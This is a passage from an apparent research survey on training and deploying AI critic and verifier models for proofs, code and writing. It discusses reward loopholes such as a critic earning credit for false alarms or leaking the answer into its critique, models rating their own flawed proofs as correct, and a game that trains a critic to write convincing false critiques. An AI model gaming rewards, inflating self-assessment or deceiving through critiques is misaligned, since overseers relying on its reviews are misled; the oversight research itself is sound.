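As the author model improved, its proofs became harder to grade by hand, so Shao and colleagues used the verifier and meta-verifier to label them automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times. The meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw, and a majority vote decided whether the flaw was real. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no reported flaw survived the checks, it received a 1. The remaining proofs were discarded or sent to experts. All the labels in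 the last two rounds of training came from this procedure, and quality checks found them in line with expert judgment. However, if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to approve that kind of error.

Meta-verification also does little to make the verifier find every flaw. One real, fatal flaw is enough to justify a grade of 0, so a verifier that finds one and misses three others can still earn the full reward. That is acceptable when only the grade is needed, but less so when an author needs a full list of things to fix.

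### Seeing whether the author can use the critique

Another way to test a critique is to give it to an author model and see whether the work improves. A model told about `/safedir_evil` can repair the function, but one given only the false warning about `..` will probably add a useless check and leave the real bug in place. If tests or an answer key can grade the revision, nobody needs to grade the critique.

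Yang and colleagues added such a test to their verdict reward. Their method, second-order rollout, samples several critiques of a solution as well as several solutions to each question. After each critique, the model revised its solution *n* times, and *k* of the revisions were correct. The critique then received a bonus of 0.7 × *k*/*n* if it had called the original solution wrong, or 0.1 × *k*/*n* if it had called it correct. In the experiments *n* was 1, to save computing power, so each critique received either the full bonus or none. The bonus still improved both the solutions and the critiques on a standard set of mathematics problems.

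The bonus helps with invented flaws, but the arithmetic reveals a side effect:

| Original solution | Critique | Revised solution | Verdict reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Names the real flaw | Right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Invents a flaw | Wrong | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right | Approves it | Right | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Right | Invents a flaw | Right | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
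| Right | Invents a flaw | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a solution is wrong, the critic now earns twice as much for identifying a real flaw as for inventing one. But when a solution is right, the critic earns 0.7 for a false alarm that the author ignores, almost as much as the 0.8 for correctly approving the solution. With the verdict reward alone, the false alarm would have earned nothing. Developers could close this loophole by giving the larger bonus only when the original solution was wrong.

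A critic can also exploit revision-based rewards by solving the problem itself and writing the answer into the critique. If the author copies that answer and the revision passes, the critic earns full credit without identifying any flaw.

### Authors who give in too easily

The reward also depends on how the author responds to criticism. Even a good critique looks useless if the author ignores it, and an author who accepts every complaint will spoil good work. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how criticism changed answers to science questions. After criticism, Qwen3-max, a large model, corrected a wrong answer on 4.7% of biology questions but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 7.0%.

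Xu and colleagues trained smaller models to respond better. The model answered a question, received a short comment that opposed the answer, supported it or asked for a check, and then answered again. The comments contained no scientific content, so the model had to re-examine its own reasoning. The reward depended on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
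| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

The penalty for staying wrong is deliberately small. When Xu and colleagues raised it to 0.4, the model made fewer useful corrections and abandoned more correct answers.

Rewarding only the correctness of the last answer barely helped a 9-billion-parameter model, which corrected 3.9% of its answers but changed 3.7% from right to wrong, a net gain of 0.2 percentage points. Separate rewards for the four outcomes raised the net gain to 4.2 points, and the weights in the table raised it to 5.1. The complete system reached 9.0 points, but part of that came from an extra model that gave a final answer based on the whole exchange. Adding this model increased the number of corrections, but it also increased the share of answers changed from right to wrong, from 1.7% to 4.6%.

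ReCrit trains the author rather than the critic, and only on questions with a definite answer, but the same breakdown is useful for training critics. A right answer that stays right after revision is no evidence that the critique was good, but when a right answer becomes wrong, the critic has done harm and should lose reward.

### Work without an answer key

No test can grade the revision of an essay or a research report, so the reward has to come from a judge. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues studied what that judge should look at in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026). When they replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the same author model, the critiques looked better when judged on their own, but the revisions hardly improved. When they kept the critiques the same and used a larger author model, the revisions improved considerably. A critique's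 value therefore depends partly on what the author model can do with it.

The TAIScore reward comes from a language model that reads the instructions, the first draft, the critique and the revision together. This judge rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the author followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the critique and the revision kept to the original instructions. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the same author revises the draft once for each. The training signal for a critique is its score minus the average of the four scores, divided by their standard deviation, so a critique gets no credit just because the draft was easy to improve.

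Kim and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones, one based only on the critique and one based only on the revision. They gave critiques from each source to the same 8-billion-parameter author model and measured how much its WritingBench score changed from the first drafts' average of 72.3.

| Feedback the author received | Change in score |
|---|---|
| A critique of some other draft | +0.55 |
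| No critique, just a request to revise | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| Critique from an untrained 120-billion-parameter model | +1.49 |
| Critic trained on the quality of its critiques | +1.90 |
| Critic trained on the quality of the revisions | +2.11 |
| Critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

This is the most direct comparison of rewards in the studies discussed here. The first three rows show how much an author improves without any relevant criticism. A developer who measured only the revision would wrongly credit the critic with that improvement, which is about one point.

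A critic could still learn to please the judge. To check, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore the critiques of 200 drafts, and it chose the same best critique out of four for 89.5% of them. This makes it less likely that the critic learned the quirks of one judge, although two language models may share a bias. A small test with people gave similar evidence. They preferred the results of the author model trained on revisions guided by the TAIScore critic to those of the one trained with the larger untrained critic on 35 of 50 prompts, with 7 ties and 7 losses.

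The critic also worked best with the author it had trained with. The author gained 3.6 points after training on revisions guided by a critic tailored to it, but only 2.3 points when the critic was tailored to a smaller Llama model. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the critic and the author in alternating rounds, which raised the author's score from 76.0 to 76.7.

A critic rewarded through revisions gains little by reporting a flaw that the author cannot fix. This is a drawback if the critique is for a human evaluator, who most needs to know about that flaw because it will still be there after the revision.

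### Playing helpful critics against misleading ones

Another approach teaches a model to tell good criticism from bad by exposing it to both. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) set up a three-role game in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*. The prover tries to solve a mathematics problem. A helpful critic points out the mistake if the solution is wrong, and a misleading critic makes one up if it is right. The prover then has to decide whether to change its solution without knowing which critic it is facing.

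The helpful critic scores 1 if a wrong solution becomes right, and the misleading critic scores 1 if a right solution becomes wrong. The prover's reward is

- 1 + η for a right solution that it keeps,
- η for a right solution that it gives up,
- 1 for a wrong solution that it corrects, and
- 0 for a wrong solution that stays wrong,

where η is a bonus for solving the problem at the first attempt. After each round, all three models train on their own successful moves. A helpful critique counts as successful if it leads to a correction in more than half of repeated attempts, and a misleading one if it fools the prover more than three-quarters of the time.

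One round of the game barely improved a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. After the second round, in which it faced a trained misleading critic, its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 49.4% to 51.7%. Its F1 score for judging whether a given step in a solution to a MATH500 problem was wrong rose from 64.4 to 71.4.

Both critics were necessary. Wang and colleagues measured how much the model's accuracy changed when it rechecked its own MATH500 solutions. Rechecking raised accuracy by 1.4 points if the model had trained with both critics, but lowered it by 0.5 points if the model had trained without the misleading critic and by 3.0 points if it had trained without the helpful one. They suggest that a model trained with only one kind of critic learns to trust criticism too much or to ignore it.

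The game is a weaker way to train the critic itself. Each critic is told whether the solution is right, so neither learns to judge whether a flaw exists. The helpful critic is not allowed to correct the solution outright, but giving the answer away doesn't lower its reward. The game also trains a model to write convincing false critiques. Developers could use that model to test other critics and evaluators, but they should keep it out of real reviews.

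### Matching the reward to the work

For proofs and other work that experts can grade, the best-supported choice is a verdict reward multiplied by a score from checking the reported flaws. A verdict reward alone takes fewer resources but is a poor choice for any critic whose explanations people will read. Developers should also have experts grade a sample of the final critiques, so that the evaluation does not depend only on the model that supplied the reward.

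Rewarding the critic based on human preference suits code and other professional work where correctness has no simple test but a skilled reader can judge a specific complaint. It works best when raters have reference flaws to compare against and can run the code or look things up. Developers who already have detailed human reviews will probably get more out of them by turning them into rubrics than by training the critic to imitate them. The reward should also penalize false claims that the rubric doesn't cover.

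If the aim is a better answer and a test can grade it, it is natural to reward the critic when the revision passes. The training data should then include many correct originals, and the critic should lose reward when the author changes a correct answer to a wrong one. An author trained to resist bad criticism, through ReCrit or the critic game, should give a cleaner signal than one that accepts every critique. For essays and reports, it is better to use a judge that reads the draft, critique and revision together, with unrelated critiques as a control.

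A critic for human evaluators needs to be rewarded for finding flaws even when the author cannot repair them. When training such a critic, developers can use revisions as one source of evidence, but they should also check directly that each reported flaw is real.

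## Choosing whether a model reviews its own work

The author model is the easiest critic to obtain, but also the one most likely to share the author's blind spots. If a model used `startswith()` in the `/safedir` function by mistake, it may catch the bug on a second look. But it will probably miss the bug again if it has never learned that neighbouring directories can share a prefix.

### Knowing about a flaw and naming it

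Saunders and colleagues had five models of increasing ability criticize their own summaries, and people judged whether the critiques were helpful. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, even when a person had found a flaw in them. But larger models' self-critiques were helpful more often, so their ability to criticize grew faster than the difficulty of criticizing their summaries.

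One possible reason is that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it. But the trend was less clear on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

They also asked whether a model can tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To put the abilities on one scale, they measured how good an answer each could deliver:

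- **Generation:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it scores as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges how severe the reported flaws are, and the answer with the less severe flaw wins.

Suppose generation, discrimination and critique yield average ratings of 5.0, 5.4 and 5.2 on a 7-point scale. Discrimination then beats generation by 0.4 points, while critique beats generation by only 0.2. The 0.2-point gap between discrimination and critique means that the model's scores reflect something about bad answers that its critiques leave out. This matters for oversight because a person can check a stated flaw but not a bare score.

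On summaries, models were better at discrimination than at critique, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew. They were also better at discrimination on logic puzzles, but on addition and reading comprehension their critiques did better than their scores. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words. Some of that knowledge may not be about flaws, though. For example, a model might recognize a contractor's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be weak.

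### What happens when models correct themselves

In 2023, asking a model to check its reasoning often made its answers worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in the commonsense test often looked relevant, and the request for a review seems to have pushed the model to switch to them.

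Some earlier studies that reported gains from self-review had used the answer key to stop the model from revising once its answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the commonsense questions rose to 89.7%. The model could not reliably judge its own reasoning, so without the key it abandoned some correct answers.

Using several copies of the model did not solve the problem. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticized each other's answers over two rounds answered 83.0% of the mathematics problems correctly, while a majority vote among nine independent answers, which used the same number of responses, got 88.2%.

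A model that leaves its own error alone may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. If the model then reaches the right answer in a share *p*<sub>own</sub> or *p*<sub>user</sub> of cases, its blind spot is

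1 − *p*<sub>own</sub> / *p*<sub>user</sub>

A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct their errors. Tsui traced the problem to training data in which authors almost never correct themselves. Training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

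These errors were inserted, however. When Tsui presented models' own errors to them as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the necessary knowledge, which changing the speaker or adding the word "Wait" can't supply.

Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length, now routinely check their own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do while solving a problem. But Lu and colleagues also found that the two newer families, having already checked their work, gained almost nothing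 from reviewing it again.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

When Shao and colleagues asked their model for a mathematical proof and an assessment of it in one reply, it tended to rate the proof as correct even where their separately trained verifier easily found flaws. The model could repair those flaws once the verifier pointed them out.

Their remedy was to reward the self-assessment as well as the proof. For a correctly formatted reply, the reward was

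*R* = 0.76 · *R*<sub>Y</sub> + 0.24 · *R*<sub>Z</sub>

*R*<sub>Y</sub> is the verifier's grade for the proof. *R*<sub>Z</sub> is the score for the self-assessment and equals the closeness of the model's own grade to the verifier's, multiplied by a meta-verification score.

| Proof | Self-assessment | *R*<sub>Y</sub> | *R*<sub>Z</sub> | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Calls it correct, with a sound analysis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
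| Minor errors | Admits them, with a sound analysis | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Calls it perfect | 0.5 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.50 |
| Worthless | Admits it, with a sound analysis | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Worthless | Calls it perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model always gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, but it gets a far higher reward for a correct proof. The reward weights therefore discourage it from deliberately writing bad proofs just because they are easy to assess.

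The formula also trains the model to judge its work as the verifier would, even where the verifier is wrong. If the verifier gives a worthless proof full marks, a model that honestly grades the proof 0 earns 0.76, while one that calls it perfect can earn 1.

Shao and colleagues trained the verifier and the proof writer for separate jobs, but the two models were related. In each round, they started the proof writer from the verifier's weights, and from the second round they started the verifier from a model that combined both skills. The trained proof writer could improve its proofs over as many as eight attempts, and the proofs it graded highest were much better than average. However, the verifier did the scoring in this experiment, so the results would not have revealed a type of flaw that both models miss.

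In a much smaller model, self-criticism improved little without a reward of its own. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to criticize each step of its reasoning. They first trained it to imitate examples with critiques by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning. The critique reward scored the model's verdict on its final answer.

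| Training | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.4% | 98.8% | 31.1% | 94.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no critique reward | 21.2% | 95.7% | 31.6% | 93.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with critique reward | 42.6% | 89.8% | 57.3% | 85.1% |

The model trained only by imitation approved nearly everything. Rewarding correct answers hardly changed how many wrong steps it flagged, but adding the critique reward nearly doubled the number. Even with that reward, the model approved more than half of its wrong answers and rejected about a tenth of its right ones. The step figures are less certain than the answer figures because another language model, GPT-5-mini, labeled the steps.

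Splitting the jobs between two copies of a model can help at a scale of 7 billion parameters. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), one copy of a Qwen model of that size learned to write programs and another learned to predict what programs would output. Using the second copy to choose among the first copy's programs worked better than training one copy for both tasks.

### Starting a new conversation

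The accuracy of a model's review also depends on whether it takes place in a new conversation or the one where the model did the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. Tests showed which patches worked. When the model rated patches in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message, a randomly chosen working patch would outrank a failing one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Most of the drop came from inflated ratings of incorrect patches.

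Merely telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually just written the patch. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers who test a reviewer on a fixed set of other people's code will therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own. Letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

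### Model-written code at OpenAI

A reviewer that is trained separately and works in a new conversation can still share its underlying model with the writer. This is true of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025. The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes.

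Trębacz and colleagues took this as a sign that the reviewer remained similarly effective on model-written code. The gap is modest but hard to interpret. The reviewer may be worse at criticizing code from its own model, or Codex's code may have fewer obvious bugs. People who hand a task to Codex may also respond differently to comments than people who wrote the code themselves.

A second test suggests that bugs in Codex's code really are harder for the reviewer to find. Trębacz and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning the reviewer could do and measured the share of known bugs it found. That share was lower for Codex's code than for human-written code, and it fell faster as reasoning was reduced. But the known bugs were ones that an earlier review model had flagged and people had confirmed. The test therefore could not count bugs that this whole line of models overlooks, which are the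 main worry when a model reviews its own work.

### Favouritism and shared mistakes

Many studies have found that language models prefer their own answers when they act as judges. Much of this apparent favouritism is confusion about which answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) took cases where a judge voted for its own answer over a better one, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge still voted for the bad answer, authorship could not be the reason.

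Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. This excess was uneven and tended to be greater in larger models. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, 19.3 percentage points more than it preferred other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points.

Newer models may show less favouritism. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that telling Mythos Preview a transcript was Claude's changed its ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The effect was larger for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. But the test used an explicit label, a kind of cue that had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' code experiments.

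Low favouritism does not make self-review safe, because approving a wrong answer out of confusion does as much harm as approving it out of bias. A model reviewing its own errors is judging problems that it got wrong, and Roytburg and colleagues found judges unreliable on such problems.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much a second model can catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. If two models each picked at random from three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement was also higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models.

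A panel of reviewers is less useful when its models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but a critique could save it if that model gives a reason somebody can check.

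### What a reviewer from another family adds

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of self-review with outside review, testing 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Each reviewer judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. They measured *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If 60% of all solutions are correct and 75% of the solutions that the reviewer accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

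Gains were smallest when models reviewed their own work and largest when a model from another family reviewed it. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. Reviewers from other families accepted more wrong answers and produced smaller gains if their own solutions resembled those of the model they were reviewing. Reasoning training made models worse at reviewing their own solutions and better at reviewing those from other families.

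The averages probably exaggerate how much more strong models gain from reviewing other models' work than their own. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from reviewing itself, while the other models it reviews include much weaker ones with more room to improve. The finding that reviewers wrongly accept more answers from models similar to them is better evidence that an outside reviewer helps, although a strong author's errors may also be harder for anyone to spot. The study measured only verdicts, so it doesn't show that outside reviewers explain flaws better.

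The benefit was also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles, where a reviewer can check the steps, than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. An outside reviewer that has never learned the relevant fact will miss the error too.

Developers who can use only one model should at least run the review in a new conversation and train the critic for that job. When a missed flaw would have serious consequences, a capable reviewer from another model family is worth adding, with its objections kept separate instead of put to a vote. The best way to choose that reviewer is to test candidates on errors the author model has made.

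## Running a critic with search, repeated passes and tools

Developers can improve a trained critic's reviews by using more computing power on each one. The critic can write many critiques and keep the best one, review the same work several times, or open other files and run the code. Repeated reviews can help, but far less than a simple probability calculation would suggest.

### Searching for a better critique

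Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT cautious, and it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on bugs that people had already caught. McAleese and colleagues countered this with Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the critic keep looking for problems and uses the reward model to choose among the resulting critiques.

CriticGPT's critiques consist of passages quoted from the answer, each followed by a comment. The search takes advantage of this format:

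1. Add the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to quote part of the answer and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the marker that ends each surviving critique, open a new quotation, and sample four continuations of each. Keep the best two again.
4. Continue until there have been four rounds of sampling.
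5. From the critiques of all four rounds, choose the one with the highest value of *r* + λ*h*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages and λ is a bonus for each passage.

The first round produces 4 critiques. Each of the 3 later rounds extends 2 critiques in 4 ways, producing 8 more. With *n* continuations, *k* survivors and *d* rounds, the total is *n* × (*k* × (*d* − 1) + 1), or 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28.

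Forcing a critic to quote another line matters because it may otherwise stop too early. If it has commented only on the error messages in the `/safedir` function, the next forced quotation might be the line with `startswith()`. But the quoted line might also be sound, and then the critic would have to invent a complaint, which the reward model would have to filter out.

The bonus λ, added for each quoted passage, controls the length of the critique. Suppose a critique with three quoted passages scores 1.0 before the bonus, and one with five scores 0.7. If λ is 0.1, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.3 to 1.2. Raising λ to 0.2 puts the longer one ahead, 1.7 to 1.6. Developers can therefore adjust λ to trade missed flaws against false alarms without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues' standard setting produced four quoted passages per critique on average.

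Search did not replace training. When McAleese and colleagues ran the same search with ordinary ChatGPT and the same reward model, its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. The quality of the reward model also limits the quality of the final choice.

### Accepting work only if every pass accepts it

A critic's output is partly random, so one pass may catch a flaw that another misses. Taking a majority vote wastes this advantage because it drops any flaw that only a minority of passes catch. If each of eight independent passes has a 40% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that at least five catch it is only 17%.

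A stricter rule than majority voting accepts the work only if every pass accepts it. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules on contest proofs. Adding passes barely changed the results under majority voting but kept improving them under the stricter rule.

The stricter rule also multiplies false alarms. Let *d* be the chance that one pass catches a flaw, and *f* the chance that it rejects sound work. With *k* independent passes, the rule catches the flaw with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup> and rejects sound work with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For *d* = 40% and *f* = 5%, this gives:

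| Passes | Flaws caught | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 8 | 98% | 34% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 96% |

In Shao and colleagues' most intensive search, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each one 64 times, making 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then paired each of the best 64 proofs with eight analyses of that proof, favouring those that reported flaws, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Rejecting a sound proof does less harm here because the model can write another. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

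### Why the passes are not independent

Measured results are far from what the formulas predict. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier for university-level proofs and accepted a proof only if all eight passes accepted it. They tested it on 94 proofs that were not in its training data. The middle row below shows what eight passes would achieve if they were independent and every proof were equally hard to judge.

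| | Flawed proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, measured | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| Eight passes, if independent | over 99.9% | 19% |
| Eight passes, measured | 85.0% | 79.4% |

The verifier's balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, rose from 79.1 to 82.1, a useful but small gain for eight times the work. The score measures only the verdicts, not the reasons for them. The passes mostly agreed with each other, which limited both the extra flaws they caught and the valid proofs they wrongly rejected.

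The gain is smaller because repeated passes tend to miss the same flaws. A 40% average detection rate could mean that the critic has a 40% chance of catching each flaw on each pass. It could also mean that the critic has an 80% chance of catching half of the flaws and never catches the other half. Eight passes would catch about 98% of all flaws in the first case, but only about 50% in the second.

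Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out the consequences for accepted work. Each pass removes the errors that are easiest to catch, so later passes face mainly errors that fool the critic. If a share *b* of errors always gets through, and a share *p* of the original answers is correct, then the share of accepted answers that are correct can never exceed

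*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

however many passes the developers add. This assumes that the critic never rejects a correct answer. For example, if half the answers are correct and the critic can never detect 10% of the errors, the limit is 0.5/0.55, or 91%.

Using different models helps only partly. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine judges gave only as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give no more information than about 2.6 independent ones.

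Blind spots also matter for searches like DeepSeekMath-V2's. A system that writes hundreds of proofs until one passes every check may find a correct proof, but it also has hundreds of chances to produce a wrong one whose errors the verifier can't detect. More passes by the same verifier can't rule this out, so the experts' grading is better evidence that the proofs are correct than the 64 acceptances.

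### Giving each pass a different task

Repeated passes are more useful when the critic checks something different each time. Huang and colleagues had the critic check a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it found an error. The critic still saw the full proof when checking a part. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini rejected about 66% of flawed proofs and accepted 92% of correct ones in one ordinary pass. With up to seven checks of this kind, it rejected 82% of flawed proofs and accepted 85% of correct ones. Splitting the proof also worked better than repeating the whole review with a similar amount of compute.

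Some of the apparent false alarms pointed to real errors. Huang and colleagues reread 20 proofs that the graders had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. Nine had critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor ones, and two of the objections were baseless. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Rejecting a proof after a single objection is therefore risky with a weak critic.

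Another remedy is to check each objection before acting on it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used one step to search a solution and its parts for possible errors. A second step checked each reported error separately, in 16 samples, to judge whether it was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. This resembles DeepSeek's meta-verification, except that the check takes place during the review.

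Nie and colleagues compared this two-step method with a vote among 16 reviews of the whole solution, using the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, for both. When each method could reject at most 5% of valid solutions, voting rejected 36% of invalid solutions to research-level problems and the two-step method rejected 58%. The two-step method also did better at every computing budget they tried. They chose the cut-offs using the test data, so both methods would probably do somewhat worse on new problems.

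In one case, the method ran on a stronger model and found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a long-standing problem in number theory. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it.

### Giving the critic the repository and a way to run code

A critic cannot find some flaws from the text under review alone, however often it rereads it. Many earlier code reviewers saw only the diff (the lines a change adds or removes) and perhaps a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues found that this approach was fast but tended to miss how a change interacts with the rest of the program.

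Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further. People judged the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Trębacz and colleagues report the combined effect of repository access and code execution, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

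Tools can help with both kinds of error because they let a critic test its suspicions. In the `/safedir` example, a critic could try both attacks on the function, drop the false complaint about `..` and report the real bug with proof.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review agents use such tools. The agents reviewed 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later found. Only 46% of the bugs were visible in the diff alone, and in two large company repositories the share was 23%. Yet the agents ran code in only about 8% of their turns and spent 75% reading and searching. The best model, Claude Opus 5, ran code somewhat more often, which sometimes helped. In one review, it downloaded about 25 archived web pages, ran the changed program on them, and found that the program failed on most of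 the livestream pages.

When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file containing it. They opened that file in 96% of reviews and commented on it in 80%, but identified the bug in only 56%. Sometimes they trusted the code's author too readily. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described the intended behavior. Running the code would have been a more reliable check.

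### How much computing power a review needs

Reviewing code can take far less computation than writing it. To write a correct change, a model may have to explore many approaches, while a critic can show that a change is wrong with a few well-chosen checks. When Trębacz and colleagues limited their reviewer's reasoning, it found a large share of the known serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens (pieces of text) that the author model had used. Allowing the reviewer more tokens mostly made it better calibrated and reduced false alarms.

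The test counted only problems that an earlier review model had raised, so it did not measure whether any new problems the reviewer found with more time were real. It may therefore understate how much a reviewer can find when given more time.

Yang and colleagues' bugs came from people instead of a review model, and on these a larger budget did find more. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, found about 36% of the bugs at its lowest reasoning setting and 57% at its highest, for 23 times the cost. They also compared several ways of getting more from a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

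| Method | Known bugs found in the top five comments | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary review | 57% | $1.80 |
| Ask for a more comprehensive list | 63% | $1.60 |
| A second agent improves the review | 60% | $3.60 |
| Combine three reviews by the same model | 61% | $6.30 |
| Combine three reviews by different models | 60% | $6.20 |
| Combine five reviews by the same model | 62% | $9.80 |

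Asking for more findings worked slightly better than combining five reviews, at a sixth of the cost. The request hardly helped Claude Opus 5, which already wrote about twice as many comments. The benchmark doesn't penalize false comments, so it doesn't count the time people would spend reading the longer lists.

Extra computing power does not always reduce false alarms. *PROBE* (2026) asked agents to search entire repositories for bugs that the maintainers later fixed. Stronger models and more reasoning found more of these bugs mainly by reporting more problems, and precision barely changed. Dividing the repository into small sets of files, each with its own session, raised recall about tenfold. *PROBE* counts a finding as correct only if it matches a bug that maintainers fixed within a set period. By its own estimate, even a perfect bug finder would reach only 26–47% precision, because many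 real bugs go unfixed for longer. To judge whether extra computing power is worthwhile, developers need to count the known bugs found and have people check a sample of the new findings.

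## Setting the balance between missed flaws and false alarms

A critic that reports more of its suspicions misses fewer flaws, but its readers spend more time on complaints that are false or trivial. Developers can choose a point between reporting every suspicion and reporting only what the critic is sure of. The best point depends on how common serious flaws are and on who has to deal with the complaints.

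### Why longer critiques catch more and err more

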